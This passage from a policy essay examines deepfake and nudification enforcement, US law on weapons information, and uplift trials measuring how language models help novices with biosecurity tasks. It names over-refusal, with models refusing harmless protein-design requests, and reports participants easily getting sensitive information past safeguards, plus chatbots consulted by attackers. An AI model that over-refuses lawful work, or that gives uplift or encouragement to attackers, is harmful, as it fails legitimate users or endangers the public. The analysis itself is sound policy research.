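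Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events displaced activity rather than suppressing it. The evidence against a general decline is convincing, but displacement probably explains only part of the rise. MrDeepfakes had accumulated fewer than 49,000 posts over several years, or well under 200 a week, and Website A alone gained several times that weekly number. Its growth also began in March, before either event. Better image generators could have increased deepfakes everywhere that spring, and a comparison with ordinary pornography would not control for that.

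The study also covers only the period before the Act was enforced. Its data end in September 2025, seven months before the first conviction and eight months before the removal duty took effect. It therefore shows that announcing a law was not enough, but not that the law has failed.

Authorities have since closed more sites. The Justice Department seized several in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized 12 domains with deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The investigation began with a complaint from one victim, and prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced it (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). They acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. No study appears to have measured where the visitors to these sites went.

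### Lawsuits against nudification services

Closing a site that displays deepfakes does not stop people from making them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into nudes. By February 2026 the city had reached two settlements and 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Eighteen months after filing the case, the city was still trying to serve papers on one defendant.

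In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits, over twice its previous monthly average. If Clothoff was among the ten, the other nine together probably lost traffic, which is consistent with users moving from weaker sites to a stronger one. Traffic might have grown much faster without the lawsuits.

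A later count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, covers more of the market. Its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. The two counts cover different sites and measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that traffic quadrupled after October.

Operators of nudifier sites can reopen at little expense after a closure. An investigator told Michigan Public that they often buy the same name under several domain extensions so that another address is ready. But they depend on a few large companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudifier sites, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Withdrawing those services could disrupt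 many sites at once, much as closing merchant accounts hurt spammers.

Restricting advertising is another way to curb nudification tools, but companies have been slow to do it. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on advertisements for nudification tools and sued a company behind several of them. It still ran more than 25,000 such advertisements that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026).

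These measures would do little about people who run models on their own computers. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They attributed over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, all downloadable models. Users also shared tutorials and altered versions of the models.

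A small group did much of this work, and its most active member produced 780 items. Restrictions on websites would barely affect that person, but might stop someone who wants one picture of a classmate and won't learn to run a model, unless he asks a stranger on 4chan to make it. About 56% of the 4chan deepfakes showed non-celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference is due to the choice of site, since MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets.

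### South Korea, Britain and the European Union

South Korea has gone furthest in punishing users. Since October 2024, possessing, buying or watching a sexual deepfake has been a crime there, punishable by up to three years in prison. The same reform raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes to seven years, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute them. The table shows the cases police recorded, and its last two periods overlap by two months.

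| Period | Recorded cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 15 |
| January to July 2024 | 297 | 42 |
| August to December 2024 | 905 | 181 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 129 |

Comparing 2023 with 2025 would misleadingly suggest that the law had failed badly, because the sharpest increase in reported cases began in August 2024, before the law changed. That month, journalists revealed that Telegram users were trading fake nudes of pupils and teachers. Students circulated lists of affected schools, and police began a special crackdown. Many people discovered that they might be victims and learned where to report it. Some of the pictures they reported were probably months old.

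The monthly average later fell by more than a quarter from its peak. This could be the first sign of deterrence, or fewer people may have come forward as publicity faded. The new offences also gave police more conduct to record, which would hide part of any decline. Police could make it easier to separate these explanations by publishing when each picture was made as well as when it was reported.

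Britain has outlawed non-consensual intimate deepfakes in stages. In England and Wales, sharing one without consent has been a specific offence since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one, or ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. That offence took effect in February 2026, after the Grok episode. It applies only if the person depicted did not consent and the accused did not reasonably believe that they had, so a woman who creates or requests an image of herself commits no crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply tools designed for making such images.

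The offence of creating an image would cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and never shares it, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not, but such a person is hard to find. On 1 April 2026, about two months after creation became a crime, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still reach 163 of the 181 nudification sites it tested from Britain, and only two checked that visitors were adults. The test came too early to judge the separate offence aimed at suppliers, many of whom are abroad.

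The European Union has chosen to regulate AI systems themselves, through a package of changes to its AI Act that bans those that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. In March 2026, the European Parliament backed a version that would exempt systems with effective safeguards. Under the deal negotiators reached in May, the ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet about its effects.

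An exemption for good safeguards would make the European rule closer to a negligence standard than to the strict liability in Minnesota's nudification law. A general-purpose image editor could stay on the market even if an occasional abusive picture got past its filter. The EU could also enforce the rule more easily against large companies such as xAI than against an anonymous website.

### What earlier laws achieved

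Laws against sharing genuine intimate images should offer better evidence because some are more than ten years old, but most of the available figures concern enforcement. In April 2015, England and Wales made it a specific crime to share such images with intent to cause distress. Police figures obtained by the BBC showed 1,160 reports by the end of that year, 61% of which led to no action. The charity Refuge later found that only 4% of the offences recorded by 24 police forces between 2019 and mid-2022 had led to a charge. These figures suggest weak deterrence, but they don't measure how many people the law discouraged.

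By 2023, 48 American states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent. They adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that acted early with those that waited, but there doesn't seem to be a good study of whether the laws reduced sharing. In a 2017 survey for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against this abuse, 79% of the 159 people who admitted sharing someone's intimate image without consent said they had not meant to hurt anyone. Some may have been excusing themselves, but the result suggests that a law limited to malicious sharing would miss many cases. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem for deepfakes of adults by also covering publication that causes unintended harm.

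### Pupils as offenders and victims

Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are children. Teenagers made up 548 of the 682 suspects whom South Korean police identified in deepfake cases in 2024, and about 100 of them were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. An American lawyer who handles such cases told Michigan Public that in most of them both the victims and the offenders were between 14 and 16.

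Surveys differ widely on how many young people have been targets of sexual deepfakes. Mantzarlis cites surveys in which about 6% of American teenagers said they had been targets, and a UNICEF survey of 11 countries that found rates as high as one child in 25 in some places. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said it had happened to them before they were adults. The surveys asked different age groups different questions, so these figures don't prove that the problem is much worse in Spain. Young people may also not know that a picture of them exists.

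In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-protection group Thorn, 2%, or about 24 people, admitted to making a sexual deepfake. The number of victims can be larger because one offender can target several classmates, but some respondents probably didn't want to confess.

Severe punishment is a poor answer to much of this behaviour. When South Korea's education ministry surveyed 2,145 secondary pupils in late 2024, 89% said that making sexual deepfakes was a crime, but 55% thought people did it as a prank. Most pupils evidently knew the law already. A prison sentence could also ruin the life of a 14-year-old who acted on impulse, and prosecutors may hesitate to seek such a sentence.

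Making the tools harder to get should work better on impulsive teenagers than on someone like Strahler, and most of the deepfake makers in Thorn's small sample said they had found their tools in an app store. Apple and Google already prohibit nudification apps, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found them in March 2026. The same searches no longer returned them in June. In July, San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

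Children could still get the apps after search results improved. In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people or put them in sexual videos. The accounts could download dozens of them even with parental controls on. Apps that Apple and Google later removed from their stores still worked on the test phones. People had downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times, but that figure includes general-purpose apps such as Grok, so most downloads were probably not for nudification.

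Some developers also hide what their apps can do. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 ordinary-looking apps that could make sexual deepfakes. App stores would not find these apps by searching for words such as "undress". The stores would have to test what each app does with a photograph of a clothed person, and repeat the test after updates. They would also have to disable banned apps already installed on phones.

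## Evidence from weapons information

Instructions for a weapon hurt nobody until a reader acts on them, whereas a fake nude can hurt someone before anybody shares it. This difference favours conduct rules for weapons information. However, a single reader with the right weapon could kill thousands of people, and a trial would come too late to save them. American courts and legislators faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and they mostly settled it by asking what whoever wrote the instructions knew or intended.

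### A magazine, a murder manual and a federal statute

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author had pieced it together without access to secret documents. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. In *United States v. Progressive*, the judge temporarily banned the article. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would infringe the magazine's rights, but mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the ban.

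*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the nearest American precedent for an output rule on weapons, because the ban applied before the article was published and did not depend on any intent to help bomb-makers. The case also suggests that such a rule can rest on an overestimate of the danger. Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), doubts that the article threatened national security, since only advanced countries have the industry to build a hydrogen bomb, and their scientists could probably have worked out the design themselves.

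The second precedent concerns *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual that James Perry used to prepare before he murdered three people for money in 1993 (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, 2013). The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, and a federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Fourth Circuit, 1997). According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the First Amendment does not protect a publisher from civil liability if it has the specific purpose of assisting crime, even when it addresses a mass audience.

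Paladin had made the relatives' case unusually easy by conceding, for that stage of the lawsuit, that it intended to help criminals. Hardly any AI provider would concede that. Paladin later settled and withdrew the book, but Volokh reports that people who did not fear a lawsuit then posted free copies online. This made the manual easier to find than when readers had to buy it by mail order.

Congress created a criminal offence in 1999. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code covers teaching people to make or use explosives, other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. It applies in two situations:

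- The speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The speaker knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) says the law took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concern about free speech. Prosecutors have rarely used it. A website operator pleaded guilty under the first provision in 2002. In 2006 a judge refused to dismiss a charge under the same provision against the activist Coronado (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*).

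### The 1997 report on bomb-making information

The wording of section 842(p) came largely from the Department of Justice (1997). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a broader ban on bomb-making information. House and Senate negotiators removed her proposal from the bill and asked the department to study the problem first.

Investigators found that bomb-making instructions were easy to get. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject, and one website listed more than 110 texts. Some of the most useful works were manuals for engineers, farmers and soldiers. The department printed the titles of several books on the subject in its report because it thought this would create no additional risk.

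It also found many links to crimes. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that suspects had downloaded from the internet. But having the literature does not prove that the suspects needed it. Bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, and the department had no data on how much of the increase, if any, was due to easier access to instructions. One bomber in Kansas admitted copying a device described in a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a murderer, which a ban on bomb manuals would not have covered.

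The department recommended a state-of-mind requirement because every publisher of such material can foresee that some reader might misuse it. If foreseeing misuse were enough for a conviction, explosives manufacturers and encyclopedia publishers would have to publish nothing to avoid the risk. A publisher who knows about one customer's plans can refuse to sell to that customer and keep selling to everyone else. Congress adopted the two offences the department drafted, but limited them to information for federal crimes of violence.

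The second offence faced its first challenge in a federal appeals court in 2025. Christopher Arthur, who sold military-style training, had spent three hours teaching an informant to defend his own home with explosives. The informant had told him that federal agents had visited the home and that he wanted to be ready when they returned. A judge sentenced Arthur to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025), two of the three judges rejected his claim that the law was overbroad. They compared the lesson to handing over the explosives and treated it as speech integral to a crime.

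Judge Roger Gregory dissented because under this law a speaker's guilt depends on what the listener intends. He imagined a physics professor who cancels a lecture on combustion, to be safe, after receiving a menacing letter from someone planning to attend. The majority replied that the speaker must know about a specific person's plan when teaching. Someone who sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and only later learns that one of them is planning an attack, has committed no offence.

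### Volokh's three exceptions

Volokh doubts that intention is a good test. *The Progressive* did not want anyone to build a bomb, and most people who reposted *Hit Man* apparently wanted to defy censorship, so a law limited to bad intentions would miss some of the speech that legislators most want to stop. Intention is also hard to prove, and a jury that dislikes a book may guess at it. He would instead let the state punish speech that substantially helps people commit crimes in three cases:

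- The speaker addresses a few people and knows they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords.
- The information could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

He is confident only about the first. The third would let the government suppress some valuable science, and researchers who can't discuss a danger openly may be slower to find a defence against it. He accepts this only to prevent catastrophes, not ordinary murders, and he thinks a slightly higher risk of homicide is something we have to tolerate to have free speech.

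### A speaker that intends nothing

A chatbot is more like Arthur than like a publisher, because it answers one person at a time and can adapt its explanation to what that person doesn't understand. Suppose a user writes that he wants to attack his former workplace and asks for help with a bomb. A human tutor who helped him would be guilty under section 842(p), but a model can't be. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the provider knew about the plan, and usually no one there has read the conversation.

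If the provider's staff review the conversation, understand it and let the user continue, then under the reasoning in Arthur's case the company might be liable for the model's later answers, but not for those it had already given. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company with millions of unread conversations is probably not deliberately ignorant of any particular one, and a careful attacker would not announce his plan anyway.

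| Rule | State of mind it requires | Whom it could cover when a chatbot gives the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Section 842(p), first offence | Intention that someone use the information for a violent federal crime | A person who has a model write a manual and posts it for attackers |
| Section 842(p), second offence | Knowledge that this recipient intends such a crime | A provider whose staff know about the user's plan |
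| Civil liability as in *Paladin* | Purpose of assisting crime | The seller of a model marketed to criminals |
| Volokh's third exception | None; the scale of the possible harm is enough | Any provider whose model helps with a weapon that could kill tens of thousands |

Only the last row, which is one scholar's proposal, would support a general output rule. A court might accept the proposal, as the Wisconsin judge accepted something similar in 1979, but a legislature could not count on that.

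### The case for refusing

Supporters of an output rule can argue that the harm would be large and irreversible. This is a sound premise for biological and nuclear weapons and for some chemical ones. It is much weaker for small explosives, which can kill several people but are no more destructive than many things the law regulates only through conduct rules.

The next premise is that punishment does not deter people who expect to die. Conduct rules can still stop them before they attack, because preparing an attack is itself a crime. The Justice Department described four members of a Minnesota anti-tax group who learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a toxin. The FBI arrested them while they were still considering whom to poison, and courts convicted them of possessing a biological weapon. Punishment may still deter accomplices who hope to survive.

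Supporters also argue that few lawful users need the most dangerous details. A nurse needs to know how to recognise and treat nerve-agent poisoning, but not how to make the agent. This distinction is less clear in biology, where the same laboratory methods are used in vaccine research and weapons development. In RefusalBench, some models refused most of the harmless protein-design requests, so providers can end up applying a narrowly written rule broadly.

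The last premise is that a refusal makes an attack less likely. It fails if attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, including from an open-weight model without a filter, or if lack of information wasn't what was stopping them. Critics argue both points, saying that the instructions are already public and that the real obstacles are skill and materials. Experiments can partly settle this disagreement, but they can't settle how large a catastrophe could be.

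### What novices can do with a model

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same task to two similar groups, only one of which can use a model. The control group usually has internet access, so these trials test the objection that the information is already public.

Early trials found little uplift from language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts gained no significant uplift from Claude 3. That result is now out of date because later models are far more capable. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The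 Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

The largest gains come from tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

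The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them to full effect. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Refusals in 2025 evidently stopped few people, though filters have improved since.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Answering these questions is different from doing lab work, and the experiment METR describes tested whether such a model could make up for a novice's lack of lab practice.

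In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher and no written procedure. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

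| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost everyone in both groups failed to complete the core tasks. The nine successes in the first row are too few to show much about the models' effect. The true success rate with models could have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without them. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further before they gave up or ran out of time, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step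 with models than without.

The trial supports the critics' view that skill is a serious obstacle. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without models increasingly believed that one would have helped.

But the trial is weak evidence about the risk at the end of 2026. The models date from mid-2025, and better models should make fewer of the errors they made about materials. The trial also tested beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Such people are also more plausible attackers. No published laboratory trial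 of similar size appears to have tested current models or trained users.

Developers' own recent tests do not fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 people had to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether the company's new model, Beam, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial was far too small to show that, with 20 participants, one of them a significant outlier. Comparing two models also can't show what either adds to an internet search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

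### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American special-forces soldier, shot himself in a rented truck just before it exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. He also had many years of military training, so his case is poor evidence that chatbots enable novices to carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't.

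In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that killed him and injured four other people. According to federal prosecutors, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending him a large quantity of a chemical for the bomb. Park died in custody before any trial. If the prosecutors are right, a refusal by the chatbot would have removed only one of at least two sources of help.

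These cases support the premise about deterrence, since both attackers died by their own actions. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because a chat log shows only that someone asked a question, much as a manual on a shelf in 1997 showed only that a suspect owned it. To find out whether the answer mattered, investigators would have to check whether an ordinary search gave the same information and whether the attacker changed his plan after reading the answer. Police and companies seldom publish enough of a conversation for outsiders to check this.

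The shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge have led to lawsuits against OpenAI. A filter on weapon-making instructions would have been largely irrelevant in these cases, because a gunman doesn't need to make a weapon. If a model contributed, it was more likely through planning advice or encouragement, which are harder to recognise and to distinguish from fiction or despair.

No biological attack involving a chatbot appears to be publicly known, so there are no cases to examine for the kind of harm that best justifies an output rule.

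### Controls on materials

Park's alleged role suggests another way to stop attacks. An attacker needs materials as well as knowledge, and a state can restrict the sale of materials without restricting what anyone may read or what a model may generate. These restrictions raise few First Amendment problems, because buying a chemical is not speech. They also work whether the buyer learned what to buy from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a library book.

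The European Union bars the public from buying certain explosive precursors (chemicals used to make explosives) above set concentrations, though people with a licence can buy some of them. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. American rules are looser. In 2007 Congress ordered a registration system for buyers of one widely used precursor, but the Department of Homeland Security appears never to have put it into operation.

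A report from a seller can expose a plot before anyone is hurt. In February 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Agents found that he was collecting bomb components and researching targets, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison. The conduct rule against preparing an attack worked because a seller noticed the order, whereas an output rule would have come too late because he already had the instructions.

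For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for revising that policy. The United States does not appear to require every supplier to screen, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

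These controls inconvenience farmers, small laboratories and hobbyists, who have to fill in forms or go without the materials. Screening software misses some dangerous orders and flags harmless ones. Many attackers use guns, knives or vehicles, and someone who can't get one chemical may choose another weapon. But a supplier usually has more information than a chatbot, because it has the customer's name, the delivery address and the quantity ordered, and it can telephone the customer before shipping anything.

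Hong and colleagues' trial is indirect evidence of how much these obstacles matter. The participants had a stocked laboratory and could request materials from a list, yet about 94% failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials without arousing suspicion. If models gradually make up for attackers' lack of skill, controls on materials will become more important, because they do not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

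### Attacks too rare to count

With fraud or deepfakes, researchers can try to count victims before and after a new rule. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for this. If an output rule halved the rate of such attacks from an average of one every 20 years to one every 40, the chance of a decade with no attack would rise from about 61% to 78%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the rule had worked. Even over two centuries, with ten attacks expected without the rule and five with it, a difference in the observed counts could easily be due to chance.

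Any claim that a rule has reduced this harm must therefore rest on indirect evidence about separate steps. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses, how much it helps a novice when it doesn't refuse, and whether other tools offer the same help. They can't run an experiment on how many people want to carry out such an attack or would give up after a refusal.

The missing number, the probability of an attack, can determine whether a filter is worthwhile. If each of the 5,000 lawful requests that the filter wrongly refuses each day is worth $1, its mistakes cost about $1.8 million a year. If an attack that kills 10,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The filter would then be worth its cost if it prevented just 2% of such attacks. If the annual chance is one in 100,000, the expected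 loss is only $1 million, and the filter would not be worth its cost even if it prevented every attack. Uplift trials can narrow the estimate of how much a refusal helps, but the chance that someone will attempt an attack remains almost entirely a matter of judgement.
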